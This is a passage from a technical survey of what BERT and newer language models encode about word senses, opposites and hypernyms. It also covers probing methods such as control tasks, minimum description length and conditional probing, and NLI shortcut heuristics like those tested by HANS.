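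A pair was labeled "same meaning" when the cosine similarity between BERT's two vectors for the word passed a threshold. This method was right 65.5 percent of the time, about halfway between guessing and human performance. Comparing the average word vector of each context, without singling out the shared word, scored 58.7 percent. By this measure, BERT's knowledge of word senses looks much weaker than it did on the Senseval data.

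The readout may explain part of the difference. A nearest-neighbour program only has to rank stored examples of one word, whereas WiC requires a single threshold for all words, even those whose vectors vary a lot without a change of sense. Senses are also less clear-cut than a dictionary suggests. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs from WiC whose senses WordNet places close together, and on a sample of those, people agreed with WordNet only 57 percent of the time. One of the errors that Wiedemann and colleagues list is an understandable confusion between *watch* as "look attentively" and *watch* as "follow with the eyes or the mind".

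### How much context BERT needs

Broader categories avoid such fine distinctions. In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) used 34 classes, such as organization and food, and words from Wikipedia that can belong to several of them. *Apple* is an organization in *Apple stock rises* and food in *Apple juice is healthy*. They trained a probe for each class at each BERT layer to predict from a word's vector whether the word belonged to that class in its sentence. Probes on the best layers reached an F1 score of almost 85.

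Zhao and colleagues also tested the topic explanation by giving the same kind of probe the average of the input vectors of all the word pieces in the sentence, before any attention. BERT's word vectors beat this average by up to 16 points, so they contain more than a list of the neighbouring words. The probe results still call for some caution, because the probes performed well even when the averaged word vectors were random numbers.

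The score rose by 4 points from the first of BERT's twelve layers to the second, kept rising more slowly, and hardly changed in the top two layers. BERT gained most from the nearest two to four words on either side, and much less from words further away. In a sentence about the Azande people, who *speak Zande*, two words of context were enough for the probe to classify *Zande* as a language, which it could not do from the word alone. The clue is obviously *speak*, and a human reader who had never heard of Zande would use it too, so relying on it is not an objectionable shortcut.

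BERT's vectors are less reliable for rare words. BERT's vocabulary splits *glutamate* into *g*, *lu*, *tama* and *te*, and the probes did not classify it as a biological term even in a sentence about brain development.

### Word senses in current models

In generative models, the layer a vector comes from seems to matter more. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied words like *mouse* (the rodent or the computer device) in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the median cosine distance between two uses of a word was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle layers and 0.42 in the late layers. However, the models' predictions of the next word kept diverging through the last layer.

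Scott and colleagues then took a word's vector from one context and inserted it into the other. When they did this in the late layers, about 95 percent of the ten most likely next words matched those of the context the vector came from. They conclude that the late layers preserve the distinction between senses in a form that cosine similarity does not fully capture.

That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is less decisive than it seems. A generative model processes text from left to right, so a word's vector can reflect only the context before it. In one of the test sentences, *The bank of the river was muddy*, only *The* comes before *bank*, so the vector for *bank* can't reflect the later word *river*. The model also predicts the next word from the vector at the current position, so a swap in the last layers is almost guaranteed to transfer the prediction. The swaps in the middle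 layers, which gave a match of 56 to 79 percent, are better evidence.

BERT uses the words on both sides of a word, and its scores on sense tests level off in its upper layers instead of falling. Ma and colleagues (2025), whose work Scott and colleagues review, compared BERT with GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 and found that the best layer for separating senses differs between model families. A poor result from a single layer is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't distinguish two senses.

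### A trace of the sentence's position

A word vector can also vary for reasons unrelated to meaning. Since each layer adds its update to the vector it receives, the input component that marks a word as part of the first or second sentence can partly survive to the top. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, show that the final vector of a word has this form:

final vector = rest + c ⊙ s

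Here s is the component for the first or second sentence, c is the combined rescaling that the layers apply, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Unless the rest happens to cancel out the sentence component, the same word in the same sense will have a slightly different vector depending on whether it is in the first or second sentence.

To measure the effect, Mickus and colleagues fed BERT pairs of consecutive sentences from novels and other books. They grouped each word's vectors by whether the word appeared in the first or second sentence, then calculated the average distance from each group's vectors to their own mean and to the other group's mean. Every group was closer to its own mean, and the difference was moderately large (0.53 standard deviations).

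This overstates the case, however, because the result is partly a matter of arithmetic. For any group of vectors v with mean m, and any other point r:

average of ‖v − r‖² = average of ‖v − m‖² + ‖m − r‖²

The last term is never negative, so a group can't be further from its own mean than from another point. Even a random split would therefore give a difference, and the difference would be larger for rare words because their means are less reliable. Mickus and colleagues found larger differences for rarer words. Comparing their split with random ones would show how much of the effect is real.

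They also compared sentences by summing the word vectors of each and taking the cosine between the sums. On SICK, the scores correlated at 0.59 with human ratings when BERT processed the sentences separately, but only 0.37 when it processed them together. The position component may contribute to this drop, but so may attention, which mixes the contents of two sentences that share an input. The problem doesn't arise for bi-encoders, which process one sentence at a time, but it could affect anyone who compares word vectors across the two halves of a cross-encoder's input.

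### Cars are trees

Knowing a word also includes knowing what kind of thing it refers to. BERT's perfect score on prompts like *a robin is a …* is based on only 18 prompts. *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) extended the set to 576 and added plural versions, such as *robins are …*. BERT had to give the right category (the word's hypernym) a higher probability than eight others. The baseline for comparison was to choose the category whose word2vec vector was closest to the word's own. Like GloVe, word2vec gives each word one fixed vector.

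| | Singular | Plural | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.5 | 44.1 | 36.6 |
| BERT, without *is a* or *are* | 30.6 | 39.8 | 20.7 |
| word2vec | 60.6 | 54.7 | 43.8 |
| Always the commonest category | 22.9 | 22.9 | 22.9 |

BERT completed *a car is a …* with *vehicle*, but *cars are …* with *trees*. Someone who knows that a car is a vehicle also knows that cars are vehicles, so Ravichander and colleagues argue that BERT's success on the singular prompts doesn't reflect a general grasp of the relation. The older word2vec, without a sentence as context, was right on both versions more often than BERT. BERT did better, at 78 percent, on pairs that occur on Wikipedia in the form "X is a Y", which suggests that it partly reproduces phrases from its training text, though such pairs may also be easier for other reasons.

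Prompts test what BERT predicts, but the vector for *cars* might contain information that the prediction doesn't reveal. The plural prompt is also a rather odd test for a model trained to fill gaps, because in ordinary English *cars are* is more likely to precede an adjective or a verb than the name of a category.

Ravichander and colleagues therefore also trained a classifier on BERT's vectors for two words, to decide whether one was a hypernym of the other. It was right 92.8 percent of the time on new words from familiar categories. On categories absent from its training data, its accuracy fell to 58.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 58.2 percent for the best fixed word vectors. The classifier had apparently learned to recognize particular categories, such as vehicles and birds, rather than the general relation of one thing being a kind of another. The data included only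 nine categories, so it had few examples from which to learn that relation.

### Why opposites look alike

Opposites are a problem for any model that learns word meanings from the surrounding words. *Happy* and *sad* both occur with *person* and *feeling*, and both fit the gap in *it was a … day*. Treating them alike in most contexts helps a model predict missing words, so their vectors end up close together, much like those of *happy* and *joyful*.

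Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested whether the difference between synonyms and antonyms is lost or just hard to see in three generative models, Pythia (70 million parameters), GPT-2 (124 million) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). In the middle layers of all three, cosine similarity barely distinguished synonyms from antonyms. But a probe that sorted word pairs into synonyms, antonyms, more general terms, more specific terms and unrelated words often got them right. At its best layer in Llama, it identified 98 percent of the antonyms and 74 percent of the synonyms, where guessing would get 20 percent. For GPT-2, it identified 73 and 54 percent. The training and test pairs had no words in common, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorizing pairs.

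The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it used both words in one sentence, such as *The word happy relates to sad*, whereas the cosine scores came from words without such a sentence. The probe was also less reliable on directional relations. When Diera and Scherp reversed the order of the words, so that "more specific" became "more general", accuracy on the pairs originally labelled "more specific" fell from 89 to 65 percent in Llama. They did not test BERT or any other encoder. Still, the result fits the evidence from word senses that cosine similarity can hide a distinction the vectors contain, though a probe can't show that the model itself uses that distinction.

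### One word changed

A model that confuses opposites can misjudge inferences. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from SNLI and made each hypothesis by replacing one word. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" contradicts "The man is holding an electric guitar", while "The girl is very sad" entails "The girl is very unhappy". The sentences in each pair share nearly all their words, so a model that equates overlap with entailment will wrongly label the first pair an entailment. All the replacement words occur in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar words can't explain a system's errors.

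| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 51.9 |
| ESIM | 65.6 |
| Looking up the two words in WordNet | 85.8 |
| Always "contradiction" | 87.4 |
| BERT, smaller | 92.2 |
| BERT, larger | 94.2 |
| Human annotators | 94.1 |

The first two systems are neural networks from before BERT, which compare the sentences word by word. InferSent, a bi-encoder, also scored 65.6 percent, according to *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018). Glockner and colleagues found that similar word vectors contributed to the errors. Decomposable Attention, which uses fixed GloVe vectors, recognized 46 percent of the contradictions when the two words had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.6, but only 20 percent when the similarity was above 0.9. ESIM could learn that two words exclude each other, but the pair had to appear in contradictions during training. Its accuracy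 was 40 percent for pairs that had never appeared in contradictions and over 98 percent for pairs that had appeared in them a hundred times.

The BERT scores come from *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019), which fine-tuned both sizes of BERT on MultiNLI. Near-human accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions and a system that always answers "contradiction" scores 87.4 percent. *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives results for each label, which rule out the possibility that BERT scores well just by favoring that answer. Its BERT, trained on SNLI, correctly labeled 93 percent of the contradictions and 98 percent of the entailments. ESIM correctly labeled 99 percent of the entailments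 but only 47 percent of the contradictions, as one would expect of a system that relies on overlap.

BERT was also sensitive to the direction of an inference. In 32 of the entailment pairs, the premise entails the hypothesis but not the reverse. When Li and colleagues swapped the two sentences, BERT's accuracy dropped by 97 percentage points, as it should if BERT no longer predicted entailment. ESIM's accuracy dropped by 25 points. The sample is tiny, but this is the same kind of knowledge that seemed fragile in the prompts about cars and robins.

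The success didn't carry over fully to other sentences. On the stress-test items that Li and colleagues used to examine antonyms, BERT scored 56 percent on genres from its training data and 48 percent on others, compared with 32 and 27 percent for ESIM. SNLI's photo captions are short and simple, and replacing a word usually changes their meaning in an obvious way. Even there, BERT missed the contradiction when two people *inside* a café were changed to two people *outside* in a sentence that already had two men outside.

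### How much of word meaning this supports

The evidence is strongest for broad differences in sense, which BERT's vectors separate without fine-tuning and better than an average of the surrounding words does. The evidence is weaker for fine distinctions, but the tests for them are also poor because people often disagree with the dictionary.

Fine-tuned BERT handles many opposites and synonyms in simple sentences, an ability that must come from the pretrained vectors and the fine-tuning together. There is much less evidence that BERT has a general concept of one thing being a kind of another, which it could apply to any word in any phrasing. Cosine similarity between word vectors is a poor test of either ability because it is sensitive to shared contexts, and opposites often appear in the same contexts.

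## What can be read from the hidden layers, and what does that prove?

A probe can find distinctions that cosine similarity misses, because it learns from labelled examples which dimensions matter. Researchers have trained probes on every layer of BERT to detect properties ranging from sentence length to who did what to whom. The probes mostly succeed, but it is less clear what their success means.

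### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT's vectors encode the tense of a sentence's main verb. The researcher collects thousands of sentences whose tense is known, runs them through BERT and stores the vectors from one layer. BERT's own weights stay frozen, because further training could add the very information the probe is meant to look for. A small classifier then learns to predict "past" or "present" from the stored vectors, and its score is its accuracy on new sentences. The simplest kind is linear:

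p(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the stored vector, and training adjusts the weights A and b. Other probes have a hidden layer of their own, so they can pick up more complicated patterns.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. Common baselines are always guessing the most frequent label, training the same kind of probe on fixed word vectors, and training it on the hidden layers of a network with random weights. If the probe does just as well on the random network, the encoder's training can't explain the result.

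### Ten questions about a sentence

The best-known set of probing tasks comes from Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*. It belongs to SentEval, a toolkit for testing sentence vectors, and has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences for each task, all taken from books. Two tasks concern the surface of the sentence, three its syntax and five its meaning. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

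| Task | Most frequent label | Averaged word vectors | Untrained network | Network trained to translate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Surface:* length, in six ranges | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 79.9 | 100 |
| *Surface:* which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 | 100 |
| *Syntax:* whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 98.0 |
| *Syntax:* depth of the grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 84.0 |
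| *Syntax:* sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 82.2 | 84.0 |
| *Meaning:* tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.5 | 85.0 |
| *Meaning:* singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| *Meaning:* singular or plural object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| *Meaning:* whether a noun or verb is out of place | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| *Meaning:* whether two clauses are swapped | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 76.2 | 85.0 |

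Both networks are the same recurrent encoder, one before training and the other after learning to translate English into German. Even the untrained one receives pretrained word vectors as input. For some tasks, the ceiling is human accuracy. For tree depth, phrases, tense and number, an automatic parser supplied the labels, so the ceiling is the share of labels that were correct in a sample of 200. A tense score of 90.5 is above that ceiling, so the probe has probably learned to reproduce some of the parser's mistakes.

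The tense task appears to test whether a vector encodes when something happened, but a probe can do well on it without any information about which verb is the main one. The task therefore has a shortcut, like the benchmarks it was supposed to explain. Averaged word vectors, which ignore word order, do nearly as well as the trained encoder. Conneau and colleagues found that this is because the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence in 95.2 percent of the test sentences.

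The out-of-place task is harder to solve from single words. In one item, *spoonful* replaces *ploy*, so that someone wonders whether a thing "was real or a spoonful". Averaged vectors barely beat guessing, but the untrained network scores 73.3 percent, and learning to translate adds only 0.1 points. People judged 62 percent of the sentences to be unaltered, whereas the probe on the untrained network classified 83 percent as altered, so the probe was probably not detecting whether a sentence was plausible.

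Conneau and colleagues also compared the probe scores of more than 40 encoders with their scores on other language tasks. Only one probing task, identifying which words a sentence contains, correlated positively with all of those other tasks. That fits the evidence from NLI that a model can score well using the words alone.

### Which layer holds what in BERT

These tasks predate BERT, but researchers soon applied the same idea to each of its layers. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used eight labelling tasks in which the probe receives only the vectors of the words being labelled. To predict that one word is the object of another, for example, the probe has to rely on the information BERT has already encoded in those two vectors.

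For each layer ℓ, they trained a probe on a weighted mix of that layer and all the layers below it. The gain from adding layer ℓ is then

Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ − 1)

and the average layer at which the gains occur, which they call the expected layer, is

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

If a probe scores 80 on the input vectors, 88 when the first layer is added, 90 with the second, 92 with the third and no better after that, the gains are 8, 2 and 2. The expected layer is the average of the layer numbers weighted by these gains, (1 × 8 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 2) / 12 = 1.5.

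In both sizes of BERT, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Traditional language software handled these tasks in roughly the same order, which explains the paper's title.

The order holds only on average. In *he smoked Toronto in the playoffs*, probes on the lower layers label Toronto as a place. Probes on later layers first identify Toronto as the thing that got smoked, then relabel it as an organization, which is correct because Toronto is a team here. So probes can identify a name's role before they correctly identify what kind of thing it refers to.

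Information about semantic relations was spread across nearly all 24 layers of the larger BERT, so "syntax low, meaning high" also oversimplifies the result. For many tasks, the biggest gains came in the first seven layers. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to "heuristic shortcuts", since shallow statistics are enough to guess many cases. The late layers matter mainly for the harder ones.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Text Representation from BERT*, ran BERT through SentEval, including the ten probing tasks. They divided each score by the best one any of their models achieved on that task, so 100 is the best result and not a perfect one. Each row below uses averaged word vectors:

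| | Similarity | Surface | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.7 | 72.1 | 71.0 | 84.6 |
| BERT, top layer | 82.2 | 66.3 | 89.5 | 97.0 |
| BERT fine-tuned on SNLI, top layer | 97.6 | 61.1 | 85.9 | 95.9 |
| BERT fine-tuned on SNLI, top and bottom layers | 98.5 | 89.4 | 92.0 | 96.0 |

Before fine-tuning, BERT was weak on similarity and surface information and strong on the rest. Training on NLI greatly improved the similarity scores, but the other three scores fell slightly. The surface score recovered only when Ma and colleagues added the bottom layer, which is closest to the original words. Adding it doubles the length of the vector. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have improved similarity without adding linguistic information that these probes detect, perhaps by making existing information easier to compare. The middle layers did best on tense and number, so the top layer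 isn't always the best place to look for meaning.

### What stands out most in the vectors

A probe tests for a property that a researcher has chosen. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, started from the vectors instead. They ran 6,507 sentences through the smaller BERT and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the resulting vectors varied most. Then they read the sentences at both ends of each direction to see what those sentences had in common.

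In layer 3, the strongest directions among the vectors for each sentence's main word, usually a verb, corresponded to particular verbs, such as *have*, *said* and *know*. In layer 11 of 12, the strongest direction accounted for 25 percent of the variation and correlated at 0.57 with sentence length, although this layer ought to hold something more abstract if BERT builds up from words to meaning. Technical instructions, including a drink recipe, fell at one end of this direction. Another direction separated short exclamations, unfinished sentences and headings from other text. Nikolaev and Padó conclude that shallow features remain prominent even in the upper layers, presumably because they help BERT with its pretraining tasks.

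This is a useful correction to the pipeline picture, but it doesn't refute the probe results, because a property can account for a tiny part of the variation and still be easy for a probe to find. Nikolaev and Padó also judged the sentences by eye and looked only at the extremes. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) found that linguistic features depend on weighted combinations of many dimensions, which a trained probe can recover. This may explain how both findings can be true.

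### Layers in newer models

Recent layer studies mostly concern large generative models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reviews evidence that models such as Llama and OLMo move from surface features to abstract ones earlier than older architectures did, and that their middle layers often hold more reusable information than the last. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports more than 54,000 probing evaluations of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. Probes did better on intermediate layers than on the final one in every model, so the last layer alone is a poor test, as it is for word senses. A layer about 60 percent of the way up was a good default.

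Researchers disagree on how much of BERT's pipeline applies to other models. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a consensus that syntax is encoded in earlier layers than meaning, and partially confirms it by analysing the geometry of the vectors. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026), however, reports that researchers have largely stopped assigning linguistic levels to layers because the earlier methods could not disentangle their results.

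*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) tested three widely used sentence-embedding models, all bi-encoders. Linear probes on their word-level vectors identified parts of speech with an accuracy of up to 0.89, and more powerful probes reached 0.94. The small gap suggests that most of this information is easy to extract, but it is unclear how the more powerful probes got the rest.

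### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe learns from examples, so it might learn the task itself and get little more from the encoder than the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a vector preserves all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

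They measured this risk with a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. Every *dog* might be an adverb, for instance, and every *run* a preposition. No knowledge of grammar helps with such tags, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

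selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 units also gets 92.8 percent of the random tags right, so its 97.3 percent on the real tags is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Its mistakes also weaken that evidence. In company names like *Environmental Systems Co.*, it often labelled *Systems* as a plural proper noun, apparently because it combined two cues, a name and a final *s*, that the linear probe kept separate.

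Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 percent against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to recognize there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags in control tasks don't resemble language. A word like *love* can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so memorizing is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. The vectors already encode which word is which, and the control task requires that information as well as the tag assigned to each word. The paper's own method, which prompts a model instead of adding a classifier, got 74 percent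 of the random tags right. By selectivity it would be the worst of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion.

Low selectivity is therefore a reason for doubt, not proof that a probe has memorized its answers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it the same way. Researchers still use the measure and have adapted it to other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a right answer when inserted elsewhere. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperform it.

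### Counting the bits

Selectivity depends on the size of the probe, and no size is obviously right. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid choosing one by measuring how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy.

They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors x₁ to xₙ, but only Alice has the labels y₁ to yₙ. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, the cost is

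L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 0.95 costs only 0.07 bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice must pay for that too. In the variational version, she sends the weights explicitly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The first term measures how far the probe's trained weights, described by a probability distribution β, depart from a distribution α agreed in advance. A more complicated probe takes more bits to describe. The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels when the weights come from β.

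The online version never sends the weights. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels at full price, both of them train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to encode the next block. They retrain after each block:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | its vectors, probe trained so far)

K is the number of possible label values. Suppose 400 labels with two possible values are sent in blocks of 100, 100 and 200. The first block takes 100 bits. If the probe then gives the right labels a probability of 0.9 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, the total is 100 + 15 + 15 = 130 bits. If a probe trained on a second set of vectors learns more slowly, with 0.6 and then 0.95, the total is 100 + 74 + 15 = 189 bits. Both probes reach 0.95, but the labels were harder to learn from the second set of vectors.

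Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large probe, and got these results with the variational code:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on grammatical ones. Description length reverses this ranking, because memorizing the random tags takes a much bigger probe. It also separated layers 1 and 2 consistently, whereas their order by accuracy changed with the random starting point of the training. Description length also distinguishes trained from untrained networks more clearly. On phrase labels, a probe on ELMo's first layer had an accuracy of 86.4 percent and a description length of 603 kilobits, compared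 with 77.6 percent and 877 kilobits for a version with random weights.

### What a vector adds to the word

A short description still doesn't show whether the information comes from the context or from the word itself. Researchers usually try to separate the two by subtracting a baseline's score. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows how this subtraction can go wrong when the vector and the baseline hold different information.

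If 90 of 100 words have only one possible part of speech, a baseline given only the word gets those 90 right, along with half of the other ten by guessing, for a score of 95. Suppose a vector encodes the part of speech only for the ten ambiguous words, and a probe on it gets those ten right plus 30 of the others by luck. Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's gives 40 − 95 = −55, which makes the vector look worthless even though it contains exactly the information that context adds.

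Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

conditional performance = Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

B is the baseline vector, φ(X) is the vector under study, and the semicolon means the two are joined end to end as input to the probe. The 0 is a placeholder of the same length as φ(X). In the example, the probe gets all 100 words right with both vectors, so the result is 100 − 95 = 5.

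If performance is measured in bits, this difference estimates a quantity called conditional V-information:

I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

H_V is the uncertainty about the property Y that remains after using the best probe of a permitted kind V, such as all linear probes. The restriction to V matters because BERT can make information easier to extract, and a measure that allows any probe ignores how hard extraction is. By such a measure, an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, and BERT's vectors can never contain more than the raw sentence.

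For RoBERTa, baseline subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information that faded was what the word alone reveals, while information that depends on context persisted into much higher layers. Switching to conditional probing made no difference for named entities or sentiment. The method also seems well suited to the tense task in SentEval. With averaged word vectors as the baseline B, it would measure only what an encoder adds to the sentence's most common tense.

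### Encoded without being needed

Even a well-controlled probe tests only what the vectors contain. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether an encoder also contains information that is useless for its task.

They built special versions of MultiNLI. In one, the main verb of every premise and every hypothesis is in the past tense, which left 69,652 training pairs. Since the tense never varies, it can't help to tell entailment from contradiction. The other two versions have only singular subjects or only singular objects. For comparison, they drew equally large random samples of ordinary MultiNLI. They trained encoders on each, froze them, and probed them for the property in question. These are the results for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states, where guessing scores 50 percent:

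| Property | Probe accuracy, ordinary training data | Probe accuracy, property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probe could detect tense almost equally well whether or not tense was useful. Its training and test sentences had different target words, so it can't have relied on memorizing those words.

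Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors the encoders started with. When the word vectors started out random and the network trained on all of MultiNLI, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. Information in an encoder built on pretrained vectors can therefore come from the vectors or from later training, and a probe can't be used to determine which. The same worry applies to a fine-tuned BERT, whose pretraining was far more extensive, though Ravichander and colleagues did not test BERT.

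The automatic rules used to filter for tense agreed with SentEval's labels only 89 percent of the time, so some variation in tense may have slipped through. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which the "sentences" were strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and a premise entailed a hypothesis if both began with the same letter. They then inserted a *c* at random into half the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it in the encoder's vectors well above chance. Smaller encoders did the main task equally well and retained less about the *c*, so part of the explanation may be that a large vector has room for information the task doesn't require.

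### What each result permits one to say

If a probe on BERT's vectors predicts a property much better than the baselines, and the gap remains under suitable controls, then the vectors contain information that predicts the property, in a form that this kind of probe can extract. That information may only correlate with the property, as the tense task shows, and the model may not use it. To show that the model does use it, researchers must remove or swap the information in the hidden states and check whether the output changes.

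A positive result can still help locate an error. Suppose a system accepts that two packages are holding women, but a simple probe can determine from the same vectors who is holding what. The error then probably comes from the decision rule or the readout rather than from missing information.

A negative result shows only that this probe, with this much training data, could not find the property in these vectors, and it can be misleading. Conneau and colleagues trained one recurrent encoder to turn a sentence into a vector from which a second network could reproduce the sentence word for word. A probe trained to identify which of 1,000 words the sentence contained was right only 17.5 percent of the time, compared with 91.6 percent for averaged word vectors. The encoder's vectors presumably contained the words, since it had been trained to preserve them, but in a form the probe could not read.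 A negative result is more convincing when several kinds of probe fail and the same probes succeed on another encoder's vectors.

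## Do fine-tuned models judge entailment by shared words, and why?

Even an accurate probe doesn't show which rule a fine-tuned model applies when it labels a pair of sentences. In NLI, word overlap is the obvious candidate, because the systems Naik and colleagues tested in 2018 mostly answered "entailment" when two sentences differed by a single word. Testing whether a model relies on shared words requires pairs that have the same words but different labels.

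### Comparatives

Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, built such pairs from comparatives. *The woman is more cheerful than the man* entails itself and contradicts *The man is more cheerful than the woman*, which has exactly the same words. Two other versions replace *more* with *less* in the hypothesis or add *not* to it, and word order again determines whether the premise entails or contradicts the hypothesis. A classifier built on averaged word vectors can therefore get at most half of the pairs right.

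InferSent, the recurrent bi-encoder trained on SNLI, has access to word order but did no better. It scored 50.4 percent on the first two versions and 45.2 percent on the one with *not*, compared with 84.8 percent on SNLI. When the two sentences had the same words, it mostly predicted "entailment". When one had *less* or *not*, it tended to predict "contradiction", largely regardless of the order.

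These habits work well on SNLI. A third of all SNLI pairs are contradictions, but among the 1,000 pairs with the most overlap, only 8.5 percent are. Contradictions make up 61 percent of pairs that contain two words with opposite meanings and 58 percent of pairs with a negation.

Dasgupta and colleagues then retrained InferSent from scratch on SNLI plus 40,000 comparatives. It got over 99 percent of new comparatives right, and its SNLI score stayed at 85 percent. The network could evidently learn to encode who is more cheerful than whom, but SNLI alone had provided little training signal for it. When they instead took an already trained InferSent and continued training it on comparatives alone, its SNLI accuracy fell to 56 percent.

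### Three heuristics and thirty templates

Comparatives are only one construction. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, covered many more with HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), the test on which BERT scored well below chance. It targets three rules that a model might pick up from MultiNLI:

| Heuristic | A premise entails … | Where the rule is right | Where it is wrong |
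|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | *The lawyer was advised by the actor.* → *The actor advised the lawyer.* | *The doctor was paid by the actor.* → *The doctor paid the actor.* |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | *Angry tourists helped the lawyer.* → *Tourists helped the lawyer.* | *The doctor near the actor danced.* → *The actor danced.* |
| Constituent | any complete phrase in its grammatical tree | *Before the actor slept, the senator ran.* → *The actor slept.* | *If the artist slept, the actor ran.* → *The artist slept.* |

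The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap. McCoy and colleagues therefore made sure that the pairs for a broader heuristic didn't also fall under a narrower one. For each heuristic, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates.

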